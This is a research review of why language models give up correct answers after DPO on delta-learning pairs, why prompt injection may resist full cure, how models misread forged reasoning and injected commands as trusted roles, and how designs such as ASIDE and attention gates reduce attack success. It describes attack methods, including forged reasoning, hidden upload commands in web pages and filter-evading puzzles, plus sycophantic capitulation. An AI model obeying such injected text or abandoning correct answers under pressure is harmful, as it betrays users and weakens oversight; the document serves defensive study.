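### Learning to capitulate from neutral data

The theory suggests checking the training data for a preference for agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that this check can fail. They challenged OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 exam-style questions it had answered correctly, using 11 objections that ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook gave a different answer. The instruction-tuned checkpoint gave up 12% of its correct answers. That share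 rose to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same through the final stage of training.

DPO needs pairs of chosen and rejected responses, but for nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers used a shortcut called delta learning instead of having the two responses compared. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response in these pairs, and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model usually writes better responses, so OLMo 3 should learn to write better ones too.

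But the student can learn anything that distinguishes the two models. If the large model writes all the chosen responses and the small model writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the choices is the logarithm of how many times more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given response. Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the implied reward for giving up a correct answer is roughly ln(22.5), or 3.1, even if no training example shows a model doing so.

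Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 students on responses from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When they trained OLMo 3 on the original delta-learning pairs alone, it gave up 35% of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels, making the tiny model's responses the chosen ones, OLMo 3 gave up 0.6%.

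The data looked harmless. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. None showed a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, classified 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's view. When only one response in a pair accepted a premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

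The model became more willing to give way even though these pairs mostly favoured accepting true premises and rejecting false ones, which should seemingly have taught it discernment. DPO may still have created an implied reward for giving way in conversation, so this result is consistent with the amplification formula. But it rules out the simplest explanation of where that reward came from, at least for OLMo 3.

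Most of the increase seems to come from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses raised capitulation less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that use both kinds of response raised it at least as much as DPO.

Blank and colleagues also tried to find the training examples responsible. Their method, which had worked for another unwanted behaviour, compares each training pair with the change in the model's internal states during DPO. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did little to reduce capitulation. Training on 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs was enough to produce the full effect, so the cause appears to be spread thinly across the dataset.

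Preference training didn't always have this effect. In Tülu 3 8B, capitulation fell slightly during DPO. The model's developers had used GPT-4-class models to choose between responses from a varied pool, so no single model wrote all the chosen ones. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled. Differences in which models wrote the responses may therefore explain part of the disagreement over whether preference training causes sycophancy.

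The objections in the experiment were always wrong, so the results show that DPO can transfer a readiness to change answers, but not whether it affects the ability to tell valid objections from invalid ones. The student trained on swapped labels kept almost all its correct answers, but it might have rejected valid corrections just as often. The tiny Qwen model may likewise keep its answers because it mostly ignores objections, not because it can tell which ones are sound. The results also come from students with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a single kind of test.

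Blank and colleagues recommend using chosen and rejected responses from models that capitulate about equally often. In practice, this could mean having a judge choose responses from a large pool. Penalising agreement in the training pairs would not have helped with OLMo 3, because the rejected responses contained slightly more agreement than the chosen ones. Its developers could have predicted the problem only by testing the two models that generated the responses.

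## Is there a proof that credulity cannot be removed?

If credulity came only from training, better training could in principle remove it. Several papers argue that no training can fully cure prompt injection, because a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. Most of their proofs show that no defence can be guaranteed to work every time, but they do not show that a well-trained model will often fail. Training also cannot teach a model to detect every false claim, because a text sometimes contains too little information for any reader to tell whether it is true.

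### One channel for instructions and data

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the model turns each token of the request and the page into a list of numbers called an embedding. It uses the same table for both, so "delete" starts with the same embedding whether the user typed it or an attacker hid it in the page. Attention then updates the state at the last position with a weighted sum of information from earlier positions, which must include the page for the model to summarise it. The same computation determines whether the next token continues the summary or begins a command to send an email, so the page's words can influence what the assistant does.

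In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares this to the American phone network of the 1960s. Anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, because the network sent its control signals down the same line as people's voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it couldn't fix the general problem while data and control shared a channel.

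Computers have a similar weakness because the standard design, named after John von Neumann, stores programs and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow attack, an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, and the computer may run it as code. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) draw the comparison part by part in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, where the embedding space corresponds to the memory and the injected prompt to the overflow.

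Engineers took about three decades to contain buffer overflows. One of their most important defences marks areas of memory as non-executable, and the processor enforces that mark regardless of what the data contains. Attackers got around it by stringing together pieces of code already in the program. Other defences also failed on their own, and attacks became difficult only when the defences were combined. If the comparison with language models holds, even a strict barrier between instructions and data would leave a model with some weaknesses.

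### The proof by Pant and colleagues

Pant and colleagues start with a security property they call Semantic-Faithful Control. It covers a model's decisions to refuse a request, use a tool, write to its memory or route a request to a particular policy. If two untrusted texts mean the same thing, the model must make each of these decisions with the same probability for both, however the texts are encoded. A model violates the property if it refuses a harmful request but complies when someone adds a meaningless string of characters, a trick that researchers demonstrated in 2023.

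The next step asks how well anything inside the model could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at an internal state. Imagine sorting all possible states into bins and recording how often trusted and untrusted text lands in each. The best strategy is to guess the more common source in every bin. If both sources are equally common overall, this strategy has an error rate of

error = ½(1 − TV)

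where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If TV is 0.98, the distributions share 2% of their probability, and the best guesser gets half of that wrong, an error of 1%. To reduce the error to one in a million, TV would have to reach 0.999998.

Pant and colleagues then show that untrusted text reaches the decision. They split the attention sum into a part from trusted positions and a part from untrusted ones. Untrusted positions enter the computation if they receive any attention, and a model that gave them none could not read the document.

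Finally, there are endless ways to write the same message, including paraphrases, other languages, lookalike characters and encodings such as base64. Training can cover only a finite number of them, and handling those correctly doesn't guarantee that the model will make the same decision on a new one. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism entirely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee the security property for every input.

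### What the proof leaves open

The theorem is about consistency, not immunity to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every hidden instruction, however the attacker encoded it, would satisfy the property. Some violations are harmless, such as a fall in a model's chance of refusing from 99.99% to 99.98% after a change of wording.

The proof also assumes that the model's internal states for trusted and untrusted text overlap. The initial embeddings do overlap, since 62–82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary user messages, depending on the model's vocabulary. But the model's decisions depend on later states, which also reflect the surrounding text. A network could use one of the thousands of numbers in each state to record who wrote the text and leave the rest for its meaning. The states would then never overlap, and the error would be zero.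 Pant and colleagues argue that full separation would leave a model unable to process user input in the same space as instructions, but using a single number to distinguish them wouldn't have that effect.

To support the assumption, they measured how far apart the states for system prompts and user messages were in Llama 3.1 8B. The distance was 0.61 at the start, peaked at 0.91 in layer 8 and fell to 0.76 in the last layer. However, they used maximum mean discrepancy, which is a different measure from the one in the assumption, and two distributions that never overlap can still have a moderate score on it. The two sets of texts also differed in content, so the distance reflects what the texts were about as well as who wrote them.

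Even where states overlap, the formula allows the error to be arbitrarily small, such as one in a billion. The error is also not an attack success rate, because mistaking a recipe for the user's own words does harm only if the recipe contains an instruction and the model acts on it. But an attacker can look for the texts that are easiest to confuse. If the attacker's best texts reduced TV to 0.5, the error on them would be 25%. Pant and colleagues include such an attacker in a further theorem but don't estimate how low TV could go.

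The last step of the proof goes further than the argument supports. It moves from showing that training on a finite set of examples can't guarantee equal treatment of a new encoding to concluding that the model does treat it differently. A model can succeed without such a guarantee. For example, models learn to add even though no finite set of sums can guarantee that they will add two new numbers correctly. The argument does support the narrower claim that passing any number of tests doesn't show that a model is safe from the next attack.

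Pant and colleagues' own experiment shows the gap between influencing a model's computation and changing its decisions. They tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and an older Mistral model, and both models refused all five. The injected text changed the length and wording of some replies, so it influenced the computation, as any input must. But they acknowledge that it didn't change any of the decisions that their property covers.

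The theorem also doesn't cover designs that enforce a separation between trusted and untrusted text, such as separate networks for each, attention that can't carry untrusted text into control decisions, or an outside program that decides which tools the model may use. It proves impossibility only for the usual design without outside help, and other designs may avoid the limit.

### Forged commands and rare behaviours

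*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives a shorter argument, which needs no assumption about internal states. Under its theorem, if a system decides what counts as a command only from the content of a single token stream, an attacker can always write text that the system will treat as a command with some probability above zero. The paper only sketches a proof, arguing that the attacker can put whatever features the model has learned to look for into the text. A processor avoids this problem because it checks a permission to determine whether something is code, instead of guessing from the data.

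"Above zero" is a very weak condition. Language models normally give every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so even a model that no attacker ever fooled in practice would meet it. Bhattarai and Vu say they aren't predicting that every system will be compromised. They accept that training can reduce the number of successful attacks, but argue that a lower rate doesn't guarantee that none will succeed.

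Role tags are a partial exception to the claim that an attacker can imitate everything. Both papers treat them as forgeable because they are tokens too, which is true if the tags are written as ordinary text or the software passes on whatever it receives. But developers can reserve a special token for each real tag and have the software break any typed imitation into ordinary tokens. Users and web pages then can't produce the real tags, so the model gets reliable evidence of where each stretch of text came from. It still has to learn to use that evidence, and experiments on how models identify roles suggest that they often rely on other cues.

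An earlier theorem concerns behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. In Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, a model is a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one with a small weight, α. A prompt that sounds like the bad component is evidence for it. By Bayes' rule, each such sentence raises that component's share of the mixture, until the model behaves almost entirely like it. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

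length = (1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Here β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart, and ε is how close the model must come to the bad component's behaviour. Suppose α is one in a billion and ε is 0.01. With a β of 5, at the low end of the range Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, each sentence typically multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 150, so just over five sentences are enough to bring the model that close. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only about 1.4 sentences. Training could even reduce the number of sentences needed if it made the bad component easier to distinguish. In one comparison, β was about five times as high after RLHF as before it.

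The theorem applies only to a model with a distinct component that keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt, though people often summarise it as a proof that prompts can elicit any behaviour a model has a nonzero chance of showing. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such a component from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used its writing as prompts instead. About three sentences were enough to make the original chat model disagreeable too, roughly as the theory predicts.

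The result matters for prompt injection because a web page can easily hold more than five sentences. But an attacker who controls only the page also has to outweigh the trusted text, and the length needed grows in proportion to the length of the trusted text. Limiting how much untrusted text a model reads could therefore help in theory.

### Can a guard outside the model do better?

Instead of changing the model, a developer might put a filter in front of it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter can't be perfect if it works by rewriting dangerous prompts, leaves safe ones unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. Suppose each prompt has a danger score and only those below 0.5 are safe. The filter must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because its output can't jump suddenly between similar prompts, it must also leave unchanged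 a prompt at exactly 0.5, which isn't safe.

A computer has checked this proof, but the basic result shows only that some prompt falls exactly on the borderline. Proving that there is a whole region of unsafe prompts requires further assumptions about how steeply the danger rises. The main theorem also doesn't apply to changes in training and architecture, or to a filter that rejects suspicious prompts, since rejection is a sudden jump.

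*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have much less computing power than the model. An attacker can hide an instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open. The model can open the puzzle and obey the instruction, but the filter can't open it and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, can't distinguish it from an innocent prompt. The proof requires a model built to behave this way. Ball and colleagues admit this is contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked contrived have led to real thefts.

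Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be inside the model, whereas Bhattarai and Vu want enforcement outside it. The two positions are compatible, because it is harder for a filter to judge text than for a monitor to block actions. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that no algorithm can read an arbitrary program and always tell whether running it would lead to a forbidden action. But a monitor that sees every action before it happens, and can stop it, can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly. Such a monitor can prevent an assistant from ever sending an email, but if the assistant is allowed to send one, the monitor can't always tell whether that email would do harm.

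Amer and colleagues also explain why impossibility proofs have so little bearing on ordinary use. For any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate, because a finite list covers nearly everything a model is likely to write. Attackers change the calculation because they don't choose their texts at random. If 1% of uses are attacks, 2% of attacks succeed and each success costs $100,000, the expected loss is $20 per use, however well the guard does on normal traffic.

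### What security agencies and developers conclude

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. His warning, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, doesn't rely on any of these theorems. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form on a website, and the site mistakenly passes it to the database as part of its own command. Sites can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never runs the input.

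According to David C, the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists for language models. A database already handles commands and data differently, and the fix enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, so training it to prioritise instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. The post instead calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who doesn't have them.

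Developers should treat the risk as permanent and use ordinary software to restrict what the system can do. While a model is reading a stranger's email, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the application may not be a good use for a language model.

OpenAI came to a similar view the same month. Fortune (2025) quotes its statement that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own separation of instructions and data. In their IEEE Spectrum essay, Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection unsolvable at one point but leave the question open elsewhere. These are all judgments based on a long run of broken defences, not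 proofs.

Even if a model always knew where each piece of text came from, it would still have to decide which outside instructions to follow. For example, a user may ask an assistant to install a program by following the steps on the program's website. The assistant then has to follow the page's instructions, but only those that serve the user's purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that assistants often need to follow instructions they find while doing a task. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Schneier likewise calls the ability of data to change what a language model does "a feature, not a bug". A strict ban on instructions from outside text would prevent many attacks, but it would also prevent some of the work that people want done.

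### When true and false reports read alike

Enforced separation is even less effective against false claims, because the software can record that a sentence came from a website, but nothing in the system records whether it is true.

If nothing in the text distinguishes true reports from false ones, a model trained to reject more reports will reject both kinds at the same rate. When most reports are true, most of those it rejects will be true as well. Training can change how many reports the model accepts, but neither a model nor a human reader can learn to tell which ones are true from the text alone.

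The formula for telling trusted text from untrusted text also applies to telling true reports from false ones, with TV measuring how differently the two read. If half of the reports are true and TV is 0.1, no reader can be right more than 55% of the time. People are usually about that accurate at spotting lies, though they may also be missing clues that a better reader would use.

A reader can still use prior knowledge and the reliability of the source. If a source that is right 90% of the time makes a yes-or-no claim, then by Bayes' rule a model with no view of its own should give the claim a probability of 90%. A model that had given it a 5% chance should raise that only to 32%, because its better information gives it grounds for doubt that the first model lacks, even though both read the same text.

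A model's prior knowledge comes from training text, which has its own limits. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured how each model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that could have appeared. A model that only matched the proportions in its training text would give the correct solution 50%.

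When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. The models did favour the correct solution over one false rule of a different kind, and Krestnikov couldn't explain why. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that predicting text doesn't by itself favour the truth over a falsehood that is equally common and equally coherent.

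Real reports are rarely identical, so the surrounding text can help. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analysed news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. One false event is therefore real but weak evidence that another in the same article is false, raising the probability to roughly 4%. The labels also record what an article presents as having happened, not whether the article is honest.

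The source of a claim is often a better clue to its truth than the wording alone. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy, gives a model an answer that appears only in an untrustworthy source. The correct response is to abstain, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the answer is right. Searching for independent reports or doing a calculation can supply more evidence. A liar can copy the style of an honest report, usually more easily than a long record of being right.

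This limit doesn't explain many of the failures in earlier experiments. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, some sources reported an impossibly narrow margin of error, so the text contained a reason for doubt. Adding valid statistics to a source with a plausible method moved the models further towards its estimate, and adding impossible statistics produced about 74% as much extra movement. The models did spot impossible statistics in isolation, but they also criticised every valid claim, so this success is weaker evidence of discernment than it seems.

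These limits apply even less to capitulation. When a user asks "Are you sure?" without giving a reason, the model receives almost no new information about the question, and it already has an answer. No theorem about channels or missing information requires it to change that answer.

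## Can models tell who is speaking, and does a different architecture help?

Role tags can protect a model only if the network uses them to determine where text came from. Experiments on several open models suggest that they classify the source of a text mainly by its style, even when the tag contradicts it. Other researchers have changed the architecture so that every token is marked with its origin. The best designs make hidden instructions much less effective, even when attackers adapt to the defense, but some attacks still succeed.

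### Measuring the perceived role

A classifier could learn to recognise roles from a model's internal states, but ordinary conversations would be poor training data. Text under a user tag usually looks like a question or a request, and text under a reasoning tag usually looks like someone working through a problem, so the classifier might learn those styles instead of the tags.

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem with what they call a role probe. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, one under each kind of tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state, to predict the tag from the state at each token. The five copies contained the same words, so the classifier could learn only from the tag's effect on the state.

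The classifier estimates the probability that each token in a text belongs to each role. The researchers first applied it to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. They ran three versions of the conversation through the model.

With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. It had never seen a conversation in training, so this suggests that it had learned something general about roles. Without tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When a user tag enclosed the whole conversation, the reasoning scored 85%, and the classifier gave it only a 2% probability of being user text.

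A linear classifier in effect measures how far a state lies along one direction. A reasoning tag and text that reads like reasoning both move the state in that direction. When the tag and the style of the text conflict, the style has the larger effect.

In a typical prompt injection, a web page contains text that reads like a user's request. Ye and colleagues imitated this by putting user messages from 200 real conversations under a tool tag. The table shows the classifier's results for these messages in four open models.

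| Model | User tag: read as user | Tool tag: read as user | Tool tag: read as tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag had some effect, since the same messages under a user tag had at most about a 5% probability of being tool text, but the effect was much too weak to change the overall reading. Position can also outweigh a tag. Tokens further from the start of the context registered less as system text, and inserting system tags made no difference. Ye and colleagues think this may be why models follow long system prompts less reliably.

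### Does the perceived role predict which attacks work?

A model normally acts on its own reasoning without rechecking it, so text that it mistakes for its own reasoning could strongly influence it. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models from 2025 had complied with at most 4% of such requests, with or without standard attacks. The forgeries raised average compliance to about 60%, with individual models ranging from 17% (the most resistant GPT-5 model) to more than 80% (o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models).

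The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the distinctive style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The average probability the classifier gave that the forged text was reasoning also fell, from 79% to 29%. The models' real reasoning scored 68%, lower than the original forgeries.

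Ye and colleagues then used the classifier to sort all 626 attempts, original and rewritten, by how much the forged text registered as reasoning. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. The classifier needed only the input, so it could predict the outcome before the model responded.

They found a similar pattern with ordinary prompt injections. An agent, which is a model that can use tools and act on its own, had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a private file. The researchers put the same command in 212 different framings. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. The relationship remained after they controlled for the role each framing claimed.

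These are strong predictions, but the researchers varied the perceived role by changing the text, which could also make a command more noticeable or persuasive. Either change might affect the command's success regardless of the perceived role. To isolate the effect of the perceived role, an experiment would have to change the model's internal states while keeping the text the same.

*A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They appear to do this by distrusting text that resembles reasoning, rather than recognising where it came from. If so, they must also distrust their real reasoning, and an attack in another style might still work. This explanation is the researchers' impression from the models' responses, since outsiders can't run role probes on closed models.

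### A structural flaw or a learned shortcut?

The method used by Ye and colleagues suggests that role confusion is at least partly learned, although they call it structural. Their classifier could recognise tags only if the tags left a trace in the model's internal states. Information about the tags therefore reaches the model, which then gives it too little weight.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to rely on tags rather than style. Requests nearly always appear under user tags and reasoning under reasoning tags, so a model can do well by relying on either the tag or the style. The style is visible in every sentence, while the tag may be thousands of tokens back. Models can also learn very specific shortcuts. In gpt-oss-20b, reasoning starts immediately after a tag, with no space before the first word. The model had learned to associate the spaceless form of a common opening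 word with reasoning, so adding or removing a single space could change how strongly it represented that word as reasoning.

If the shortcut is learned, training on examples in which style and tag conflict might correct it, but might also teach a different shortcut. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models trained to separate roles learned to rely on the position of the text.

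The role probe could also miss information about roles, because it finds only one direction that separates tags in neutral text, and a network could store the same information elsewhere. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *ASIDE*. They trained a classifier on prompts in which half of the passages supplied as data were really instructions, so that wording alone wouldn't reveal which was which. After several layers, the classifier could reliably separate instructions from data, even in models with a standard architecture. However, the data always came after the instruction, so the classifier may have relied on position.

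The architecture still makes a model more likely to learn the shortcut. A standard model gives a word the same embedding regardless of who wrote it, so it must infer the word's role from a few tag tokens and the surrounding text. A designer can instead mark every token with its role. If that helps when the training data stays the same, the architecture must be part of the problem.

### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

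Comparing designs requires a measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, along with a benchmark called SEP. Each of its 9,160 items contains a task, a text to work on, and an unrelated extra instruction with an easily recognised answer. In an example Willison gives in *SEP Dataset*, the task is to modernise the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and the extra instruction asks which river runs through London. If "Thames" appears in the output, the model has followed the extra instruction.

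The benchmark presents each extra instruction once as part of the task, where the model should follow it, and once inside the text, where the model should ignore it. Suppose a model follows 600 of 1,000 extra instructions when they are part of the task. Its utility is 60%. If it still follows 180 of those 600 when they are inside the text, it ignores the other 420, so its separation score is 420 out of 600, or 70%.

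The separation score and utility are both needed, just as a test of credulity needs true claims as well as false ones. A model that has become reluctant to follow any extra instruction may get a better separation score without getting better at telling the two places apart, but its utility would fall.

None of the models in the original study separated instructions from data reliably. Changing the prompts or fine-tuning the models didn't solve the problem.

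### Marking every token

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early way to mark each token with its source. The method learns one list of numbers for each of four sources: system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. It then adds the matching list to each token's embedding. Wu and colleagues argue that a few tags at the boundaries between sources give a weak signal that is likely to fade over a long document. In single-turn tests on Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, segment embeddings raised average resistance to attack by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another.

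ASIDE marks data by rotating its embeddings, which adds no learned parameters. It splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). This puts the data version of a word at right angles to the instruction version. Because all data tokens rotate the same way, their relationships to one another don't change, and the model can reuse much of what it learned in pretraining. When Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on one model, 90 degrees gave the best separation.

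The software selects what to rotate based on where the text came from. In an email assistant, for example, it would rotate every email and leave the user's request alone. An attacker can write anything in an email but can't prevent the rotation.

Zverev and colleagues tested six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned three versions of each on the same 51,800 ordinary examples, none of which contained an attack. The standard version had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was data and which was instructions, the second used segment embeddings, and the third used ASIDE. The table gives results for four of the models on attacks that hide an instruction to output a particular word.

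| Model | Separation: standard | Separation: segment embeddings | Separation: ASIDE | Attack success: standard | Attack success: ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 47.0% | 8.1% |

ASIDE improved separation in all six models, by 12 to 44 percentage points. Qwen3's utility also rose, from 58.9% to 66.3%, so the model became better at telling the two places apart. The largest gain, in Mistral 7B, is less convincing because utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute the fall to a fragile test, because ASIDE slightly improved Mistral's score on a separate measure of how well it answers requests. In most of the other models, neither measure of usefulness changed much.

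Better separation didn't always mean better resistance to attack. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest separation score of the three Llama models, at 83.1%, but the attacks in the table succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the standard version. Qwen3 improved much more, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the standard version's results varied greatly across three runs.

Across the six models, ASIDE cut the average success rate of these attacks from 45.6% to 28.1%. On a second benchmark, it cut the rate from 14.7% to 4.9% for injections in ordinary text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for those in code. It helped less when the user was the attacker. On four benchmarks of such attacks, the success rate fell by about nine percentage points on two, by less than three on a third, and didn't change on the fourth.

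The base models and training examples were the same in all three versions, so the gains must have come from the change in design. But the rotation has no built-in meaning, so the models had to learn from the training examples that they should process rotated text, not obey it.

Another experiment comes close to the missing test of perceived role. Zverev and colleagues took models trained with ASIDE and gave the tokens of a hidden instruction their unrotated embeddings, without changing any words. The models then followed the instruction almost twice as often. The rotation therefore affects whether a model obeys, at least in a model that has learned to use it.

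Segment embeddings made almost no difference on average in this comparison, unlike in Wu and colleagues' own tests. This may be because their effect weakens in later layers. With either method, a classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly in the first layer, but with segment embeddings its accuracy later fell to about the level of a standard model. That doesn't explain why Wu and colleagues found such large gains, and the two teams used different training data and prompts. ASIDE was not always better. On Qwen3, segment embeddings reduced the success of attacks by users more than ASIDE did on three of the four benchmarks.

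Zverev and colleagues deliberately limited ASIDE to single-turn tasks, in which the model gets one instruction and one piece of data. An agent has a harder job because it calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, and may repeat this many times. They also fixed the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep changing an injection until it works.

### Newer designs and adaptive attackers

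Several teams have since tried other ways to mark the source of text. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds annotations that an operator can switch on for each request. It cut the success rate of 165 fixed attacks against Llama 3.1 8B from 50.9% to 8.5%, whereas ASIDE cut it from 49.9% to 36.6%.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also changed the attention mechanism. They give every token one of four source labels and add a number to the attention score between two tokens, depending on their labels. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so adding −5 would multiply a token's weight by about 0.007, before the model rescales the weights to add up to one. The number is strongly negative when the assistant's own tokens attend to untrusted text, which leaves that text with very little influence.

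Zhang and colleagues report almost no successful attacks on models with up to 8 billion parameters, even when attackers could use the model's weights to design them. However, their training examples labelled the injected passage as untrusted and the rest of the document as permitted, and real web pages don't come with attacks marked. Software could label the whole page as untrusted, a simple policy they suggest, but the model would then also struggle to read the parts the user wanted summarised. The low success rates may therefore not carry over to ordinary web pages.

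*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective design. Some of a model's attention heads help it follow instructions, while others copy or interpret text. The design gives each head its own learned gates, which control how much attention it pays to trusted and untrusted text. Suppose a head gives equal weight to a user's request and an injected command. If its gates multiply the first weight by 1 and the second by 0.1, the request gets 91% of the attention and the command gets 9%. Another head can keep reading the untrusted text, so the model can still summarise it.

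They added these gates to gpt-oss-20b and to Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than five times as many parameters as the largest model in the original ASIDE tests. They trained only the gates, which have 46,080 parameters in the Llama model. Each training example paired a preferred response that followed the user with a rejected one that followed an injection. For comparison, they trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples with SecAlign, a defence that adjusts a model's ordinary weights, and tested an existing SecAlign version of Llama.

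Shilov and colleagues simulated an adaptive attacker by training another language model to rewrite injections until they worked against a particular target. They then tried each attacker on the other targets. The table shows the highest success rate any attacker achieved against each model.

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
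| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Before the attackers adapted, their success rate against gpt-oss-20b on the same benchmark was 0%, even without an added defence. ASIDE's results came from fixed attacks, so they may also overstate how safe it is.

Attack success rates against the gated models may be low partly because of how the attackers were trained. An attacker training against the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded only 3.2% of the time, so it got little feedback about what worked. Attackers trained against SecAlign did better against the gates than attackers trained against the gates. A more persistent or better-designed attacker might find weaknesses that these missed.

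Shilov and colleagues also gave an attacker full access to the weights of gpt-oss-20b. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to refine an existing attack over 50 rounds to beat the gates. The resulting attack succeeded in half of the test cases both with and without the gates, but needed about three times as much computation with them. The gates can almost close, but never completely, so untrusted text can always have some influence. They therefore don't provide the guarantee that Pant and colleagues say is impossible without enforced separation.

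The gates also changed the perceived role of text. When Shilov and colleagues repeated Ye and colleagues' method on gpt-oss-20b, the classifier recognised tool output much more accurately with the gates, and rated injected commands as less like user text. This fits the idea that role confusion helps attacks succeed, but doesn't prove it, because the gates also directly reduce the influence of untrusted text.

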